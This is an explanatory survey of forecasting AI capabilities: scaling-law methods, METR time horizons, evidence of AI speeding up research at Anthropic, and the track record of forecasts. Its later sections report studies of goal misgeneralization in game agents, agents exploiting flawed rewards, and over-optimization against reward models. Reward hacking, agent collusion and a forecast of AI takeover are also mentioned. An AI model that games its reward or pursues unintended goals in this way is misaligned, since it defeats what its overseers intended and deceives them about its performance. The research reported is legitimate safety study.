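| van Adrichem and colleagues | A much larger model from the same series | 1,000 times | Under 3 points | 13 points |
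| Zhang and colleagues | Models released in the next period | None | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |

The first three errors are percentage points of accuracy. The last is a different measure and isn't comparable with them.

### The rest of a training run

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the progress of larger ones. They gave it the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network forecasts a new run from the accuracy in the first fifth of that run and the probabilities the new model gives to 256,000 pieces of validation text.

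The simpler method, a fixed S-shaped curve, made larger errors even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that could learn from past accuracy, and the other 10% came from the probabilities.

The network also estimates how uncertain its forecasts are, and its 80% intervals contained the true result 77.6% of the time. But it was wrong almost a quarter of the time when predicting which of two training runs would finish with the higher score, while the fixed curve was wrong more than a third of the time. All the tasks were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

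Patel and colleagues start from the idea that a model may rank the right next step in someone else's solution highly before it can solve the problem itself. They run an expert's solution through the model and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. They call such statistics proxy metrics and test 80 of them. A proxy can improve steadily while the model's score on the task is still close to chance.

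One experiment used copies of a model called OLMo-3-7B, saved during the first 80,000 training steps, to forecast its accuracy at step 1.4 million. The forecasts came from three curves, which related accuracy to a proxy, to loss and to compute. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, all three curves fitted the early data closely, but the forecast based on loss was off by 9.4 points, compared with only 0.3 points for the one based on a proxy. A close fit to early results is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

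The average error in the table doesn't show how much the proxy's accuracy varied between tasks. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tasks. On one set of science questions, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. This variation matters for safety because evaluators often want to forecast one dangerous ability rather than an average over many harmless ones.

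To forecast accuracy from a proxy, developers need both the curve that relates the two and a prediction of the proxy's future value. Patel and colleagues tested this prediction separately on six harder reasoning tasks. They extrapolated the proxies to about four times the compute, with an average error equal to 3% of the range each proxy covered during training. All of this evidence comes from one model of one size, so it doesn't establish that the same curves hold for a larger model.

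### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem and colleagues deal with scores near zero by making the test easier. They give a model part of a worked solution, measure how much its accuracy improves, and repeat this with different amounts of help. They then fit a single equation to all the results. Without the terms that set a minimum and maximum score, it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

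C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted. Compute and help both raise z, so a given amount of help has the same effect as some increase in compute.

In this invented example, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47, and compute is measured in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations.

| Training compute | No help | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
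| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²³ FLOPs (forecast) | 27% | 88% | 99% |

In the column without help, the two smaller models would be hard to tell apart from models that can't do the task at all. The other columns show how quickly accuracy rises with compute and how much extra compute would match the effect of the help. Here, raising H from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, so the equation predicts that the largest model will score 27% without help.

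The test used Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in training compute, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the 10²³ model scored 25.9%. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the 10²³ model's score to within three percentage points. An ordinary curve gave a forecast 12 points too low, even when they included models of up to 10²² FLOPs.

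Showing these small models the solution wasn't enough, because those below 10²² FLOPs got at most 12% right even when given all of the working except the final answer. The researchers instead used a stronger model, which was given the full solution, as a teacher. They added its next-token predictions to the small model's own, with a weight that set the amount of help.

They also used simpler hints to forecast the scores of larger models in four post-trained families. The ordinary curve sometimes failed badly on these. From the two smallest models in one family, it predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on a difficult mathematics contest, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points. Across all the families and tests, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

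This is good evidence that some apparently sudden gains are predictable. But hints require a benchmark with verified solutions, and the version that worked best on Delphi also required a stronger model. Researchers can get both when studying small models and school mathematics, but they would have much more trouble getting them for an ability that no person or existing system has. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish it, but they haven't tested this.

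### Models released later

Zhang and colleagues use thousands of models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate a score that 98% of models should not exceed, and they call the resulting curve a capability boundary. They fit the boundary to models from one period, in most cases three months long, and check how many models from the next period fall below it. They compare only models within the same range of compute, so the experiment tests whether the relationship between compute and scores is stable over time, but not whether it holds for larger models.

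On four of the six tasks, the proportion of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This alone doesn't show that the boundary was precise, because a boundary too high for any model to exceed would also be within two points. The researchers therefore used a second measure that accounts for how far the scores lie from the boundary, and it was also stable on those four tasks.

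Difficult mathematics was the main exception, because its boundary kept moving up. Using a related statistical model of size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the beginning of their data to 94% at the end. On a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. An evaluator who used the earliest releases to judge what models of this size could do in mathematics would have greatly underestimated later ones.

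### Runs that differ only by chance

Developers start training with random weights and usually shuffle the data. A number called the random seed determines both the weights and the order of the data. Two models that differ only in their seed may get different scores.

van Adrichem and colleagues found that this variation can spoil a forecast. The original Delphi series had only one seed at most amounts of compute, so they trained extra models and averaged the results. With the averages, their forecasts of the largest model had a mean error of 3.3 points. With only the original seeds, the error was 10.2 points. There is still only one model at 10²³ FLOPs, so nobody knows how much its score of 25.9% owes to chance.

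Averaging across runs helps reveal a trend but can hide what happens in a single run. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model either learns a method and scores 90% on a task or fails to learn it and scores 0%. If the share of runs that learn the method rises with model size from 10% to 30% to 50%, the average score rises steadily from 9% to 27% to 45%, although no individual model gets any of these scores.

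For a developer who can afford only one very large run, a forecast that the model has an even chance of having the ability would be more useful than the average of 45%, which would be misleading. Evaluators would need to prepare for both outcomes, and the next model could gain or lose the ability by chance.

Differences between model families can cause larger prediction errors than chance does. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the fixed curves were most accurate on runs with a new seed. Their errors were about four times as large on models from new families, which differed in data, size and design.

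### Gains from reinforcement learning

Scaling laws based on pretraining compute leave out the gains from post-training, including reinforcement learning. There is much less evidence about whether developers can extrapolate those gains.

Patel and colleagues followed their proxies through the post-training of a reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B and extrapolated them to nearly twice the training compute on five tasks. The average error was 3.8% of each proxy's range, only slightly higher than in pretraining. The proxies also ranked the saved copies of the model in much the same order as the copies' real scores did.

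A doubling is a short extrapolation compared with the thousandfold one on Delphi, and the extrapolated quantity was a proxy for the score. Post-training can also combine reinforcement learning with other methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The result gives a developer some reason to expect the next stretch of a run to resemble the last, but it doesn't support a forecast of what ten or a hundred times as much reinforcement learning would do.

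The hinted forecasts for post-trained families are also relevant, but they predicted a larger model's score from smaller models that had already gone through post-training. They don't show how one model's score changes with the amount of post-training, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to continue training it.

### Using a familiar recipe and changing it

A training recipe includes the data, the design of the network and the methods used to train it. In the most successful long forecast, on Delphi, the recipe stayed fixed and only the scale changed. Forecasts are less reliable when the recipe also changes.

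Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models that differed only in the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material in their training text. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning, so a curve fitted to one would have given the wrong forecast for the other. Developers routinely make small changes to these proportions.

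Predicting abilities from loss doesn't solve this problem. The 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models of different sizes or designs have similar abilities when their loss is equal, as long as the data stays the same. The researchers accept that changing the data breaks this relationship. For example, in a 2025 analysis by Lourie and colleagues, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster at answering questions than models trained on another, but the order reversed when loss was measured on programming code instead of ordinary text.

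Developers can investigate a new recipe by training another series of small models with it. Lourie and colleagues tried this on the old question of whether to place the layers that stabilise a transformer's internal values before or after the main computation in each block. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same conclusion by training models of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million weights, using about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion weights.

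Even here, the long-range forecast depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they were, placing the layers before the computation remained better at every size. If the irreducible loss could differ between designs, the fitted curves eventually crossed and the other design became better. The small models were good evidence about which design worked better at nearby sizes, but they couldn't determine which would work better at much larger ones.

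This limits what each side in the debate over rapid gains can conclude from scaling experiments. A developer who trains a larger model with a familiar recipe can sometimes forecast its scores to within a few points, even when small models appear to lack the ability. Emergence in small-scale tests is therefore weak evidence that a gain was unpredictable. But developers can't use these forecasts for training recipes that haven't been invented yet, and Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results show that better methods can, within a few years, change what a model of a given size can do.

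A forecast of a system's abilities also does not predict how the system will use them. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will eventually help developers control behaviour such as collusion between agents or reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its work. They tested their method on mathematics problems and exam questions, whose correct answers do not change after deployment.

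## Measured AI progress and the record of forecasts

Scaling experiments usually hold the training recipe fixed, but companies keep changing theirs, so the results of released systems give a more realistic idea of how predictable progress has been. Overall progress looks fairly smooth, but scores on some individual tests have risen from near zero to a passing mark within months.

### A steady index and an abrupt test

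OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The increase is about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% using the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models from different developers.

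Both results can be right, because a test with a fixed difficulty only registers progress over a limited range of ability. A simple version of the relationship is the S-shaped curve that also underlies hinted scaling laws:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is a model's ability on the index, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and s sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. With invented values of D = 165 and s = 0.5, steady gains in ability produce these scores:

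| Ability | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.06% | 0.7% | 8% | 50% | 92% |

At 15 points a year, the columns are four months apart. The first two alone show a test that models can't do, but a year later models have nearly mastered it.

The actual rise on ARC-AGI-3 was steeper than this. Since the index rose by about 7 points, s would have to be about 0.8 to fit that rise, unless Astra improved more on these puzzles than it did overall, which it could well have done. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A combined index stays smooth as long as its parts don't all jump at once.

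Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same period, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this score came from different scaffolding, called the Provider Adapter. Changing the scaffolding alone raised the score by 37 points, so an evaluator who tested Astra only with the standard software would have underestimated what it could do in another operating context.

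A combined index is therefore of little use for predicting when a model will gain one particular dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks one such ability by estimating the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even the revised trend. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times, so a company that had planned its defences around the first would have expected less than half the growth implied by the second.

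### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and uses those times to measure each task's difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

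For GPT-5, METR's first figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as listed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve that passes close to both points is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/137)^0.8), with t in minutes.

GPT-5 has an estimated 93% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 17% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. So a model with a two-hour horizon fails at some short tasks and completes some very long ones. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, and a model may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

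In its original 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the first year included.

| First year included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
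| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

These differences matter for planning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. To reach 40 hours, a working week, the horizon has to double 2.9 times, which takes about 19 months at the slowest rate in the table and eight and a half months at the fastest. The measured rate depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress since 2023 look faster.

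METR regards horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under three hours to over twelve. Once a model completes nearly every task, it has too few failures to show where its success rate falls to half, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could get much the same results as one with a horizon of 60. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded collection as nearly saturated.

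Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed and for tasks that few people attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error varied with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

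*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, reports that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

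### Results on real work

METR can only use tasks that someone can score, which excludes much of what people do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

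In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such figures with what benchmarks would predict. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the relevant area might work up to ten times as fast. Naam thinks the rest reflects how much messier real work is.

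He makes a strong case that a 30-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for most of a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this with a separate test on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

His case for slow growth is weaker. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months and more than doubled it on the longer ones. The 80% threshold also gives a different horizon from the 50% one, since a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so if they assign harder ones as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

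### How much AI speeds up AI research

The models of self-improvement described earlier depend on how much AI systems contribute to AI research, and companies began to publish figures on this in 2026. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, and humans may still have supervised the work that Claude led. In September, Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its overall progress.

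METR (2026) had already criticised this sort of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected that the company's staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions, and that the survey's framing could affect the answers. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Figures on code output have a different weakness, because work other than coding can become the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to show why a company can produce many times more code without speeding up its research nearly as much.

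METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a best guess of about 80% for AI's share.

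The 1.9 figure doesn't clearly contradict what Anthropic said in September. It is slightly below two, its interval extends well to either side, and it includes models that Anthropic finished training later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside the company could therefore have followed every release and still missed the acceleration.

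Outsiders can't check the explanation either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam offers two other explanations. One is that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading companies. The other is faster growth in spending and other inputs, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. METR's account deserves more weight on this point because its staff saw the internal data, but readers have to trust its judgment.

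If the twofold figure is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose capability grows by two units a year, one from more training compute and one from better algorithms. To reach four units a year with no change in compute growth, algorithms must supply three units, three times as many as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each, that threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for different values and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

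Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since METR got the staff figure from informal polls and interviews. The calculation also depends on an assumed relationship between labour and experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates show how uncertain that relationship is. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain when they estimated that self-improvement could not yet sustain its own acceleration, so their estimate would need to be redone if the newer figure is even roughly right.

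Assigning tools at random is a better way to measure the gain. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison doesn't depend on participants' opinions of their own productivity. But it covers a single task with an easily measured result, and it compares two models rather than work with and without AI.

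### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2021, entrants in a contest organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored about 7%, and they expected the top score to reach about 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, roughly what they had forecast for 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%. Both groups gave lower odds than Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters also gave lower odds than Christiano.

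People who follow the field closely have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by the following month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with her analysis of METR's report, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

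It is also easy to find forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on a software engineering benchmark by the end of August. Commenters on tdo's post put the best score at about 75%. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, later judged that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as they had forecast. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, expected dates for general AI have at times moved later, so forecasters there had expected faster progress than they saw.

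A comment on tdo's post shows how quickly such a verdict can become outdated. The commenter considered GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the steepest curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how a model would get to eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months after the forecast date.

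How well the scenario has held up so far depends on which part you check. Mowshowitz calculates that METR's twofold acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam finds that the scenario's curve overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that models can complete. A forecaster could have overestimated how reliably models would do long tasks while underestimating how much unreliable help would speed up research.

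METR's report led several prominent forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes a new update from the AI Futures Project and a series of talks by Christiano. Christiano, an advocate of gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%. He complains that people revised their forecasts in response to one report when the companies had been saying similar things for months.

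These forecasts aren't a random sample, and people tend to remember the most surprising misses. Still, they suggest that a forecaster's past errors are a poor guide to whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. Forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low, particularly for mathematics, where developers can train models on problems whose answers are easy to check. That tendency may not carry over to work that nobody can score automatically.

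### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence on acceleration existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

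The main split was between company researchers and academics. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One former company researcher attributed the optimism to having seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. A professor said that academics are expected to be critical, and a doctoral student said that anyone at a university who brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being taken for a crackpot. Participants also said that people who already believe in fast progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies gain from exaggerating it.

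The study by Field and colleagues is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the number on each side. The researchers don't claim to measure what the profession thinks. They invited 182 people, some found through a search for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. One author did most of the interpretation alone, and the team used Claude to help sort participants into categories.

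Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Some thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of ideas. METR's later findings fit this distinction well. Models sped up much of the work at Anthropic, but their designs for new evaluations were of no use to METR's staff. The academics may therefore have been right that good ideas were an obstacle but underestimated how much progress was possible without removing it.

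Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that those who expected internal use were right to take the possibility seriously. If companies commonly withhold such models, public benchmarks will lag further behind the systems that matter most.

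### When the process behind a trend changes

A trend line can steepen even if nothing in the underlying process has sped up. Todd gives the example of revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, and 6.4-fold in the third.

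The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 also has more than one possible explanation. Developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which works especially well for mathematics and programming. If a company spends 1% of its training budget on this and multiplies the share by ten each year, the share reaches 100% after two years and can't rise further. Progress would then slow. AI systems may also have begun to speed up research, in which case progress could continue to accelerate. Both explanations imply the same trend for a while, so measurements of time horizons can't distinguish them until growth has already slowed or accelerated further.

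Telling them apart requires evidence about the process as well as its results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to choose its improvements, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and tested the results. A better final system may just result from a lucky run, or from a long search by a method that never improved.

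Researchers can test whether a system has become better at improving systems by giving its earlier and later versions the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed this kind of improvement, only four made such a comparison. Nobody has published one for a leading company's research programme. That would require last year's models and this year's models to each develop a successor from the same starting point with the same number of chips.

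## Tests and incidents in which AI systems met new operating contexts

To find out whether a system's good behaviour carries over to a new operating context, researchers have to change the context, or the system's abilities, and watch what happens, because capability measurements can't show this. Researchers began with small agents in video games and simulations, where they could control every detail. In 2026, developers and evaluators also reported what much more capable agents had done when they reached real computer systems.

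### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

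They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition compares two explanations of τ, the record of what the agent did. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent was following an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

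p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues think an agent that fails while keeping its skills could be more dangerous than one that becomes incompetent and walks into walls, because the capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations.

When the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. In a similar game, a mouse was first trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. That agent kept relying on the corner until training spread the cheese over quite a large area. So it is hard to know in advance how much variety in training is enough.

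Developers also have to know what to vary in their tests. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a developer who hadn't thought to separate the two would have had no reason to run this test.

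In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for most of them. Greater ability may not correct this kind of error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would reduce its blunders, but if it misjudged which results were desirable, they could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

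A different training method may do better. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin only slightly more often than an agent ignoring it would have by accident. Another agent, which kept training in the changed levels without any information about rewards there, learned to go for the coin. This is encouraging for people who expect to correct systems as they go, provided a system can first encounter the new situations where its mistakes do no harm.

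### Abilities and a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents whose reward was slightly wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. They built nine flawed rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of a Covid epidemic, a simulated patient with diabetes, and an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true ones. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

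In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy road. The true objective was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are travelling three kilometres, and they can all drive at 60 km/h if the car merges, while stopping it for an hour lets the other 19 drive at 75 km/h. Stopping it would raise the average speed but also lengthen the average journey.

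| Strategy | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 60 km/h | 3.0 minutes |
| Stop one car | 71 km/h | 5.4 minutes |

The agent's reward rose, but the passengers were worse off. Larger networks did worse on the true objective for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, performance dropped abruptly when the network reached a critical size and the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case.

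Giving agents finer control over their actions had a similar effect in the traffic simulator, even when the network stayed the same size, which fits the idea that additional options can cause trouble without any change of goal. The other four rewards caused no such problem. For example, one reward in the Atari game encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was its score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. The type of flaw also seemed to matter. Rewards that replaced one consideration with another, such as using speed instead of journey time, caused trouble in three cases out of four, compared with one out of four for rewards that gave the right considerations the wrong weights.

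### A predictable decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a much more orderly pattern in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a second model to score well with it. The answers improve at first, but then get worse as the second model exploits the reward model's errors, a problem called over-optimization. Since human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized against those, and used the large one to measure the true quality of the answers.

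The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one the smaller reward model likes best. True quality R then followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and researchers fit α and β to the results. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

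| Answers to choose from | 1 | 10 | 148 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The fitted values changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate the peak for a new one. The researchers also compared two answering models, one five times the size of the other, and the larger one didn't over-optimize more.

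Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than it supports the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to training methods that don't use a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues' own results suggest one reason such a law could be difficult to find. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and improved only with more data.

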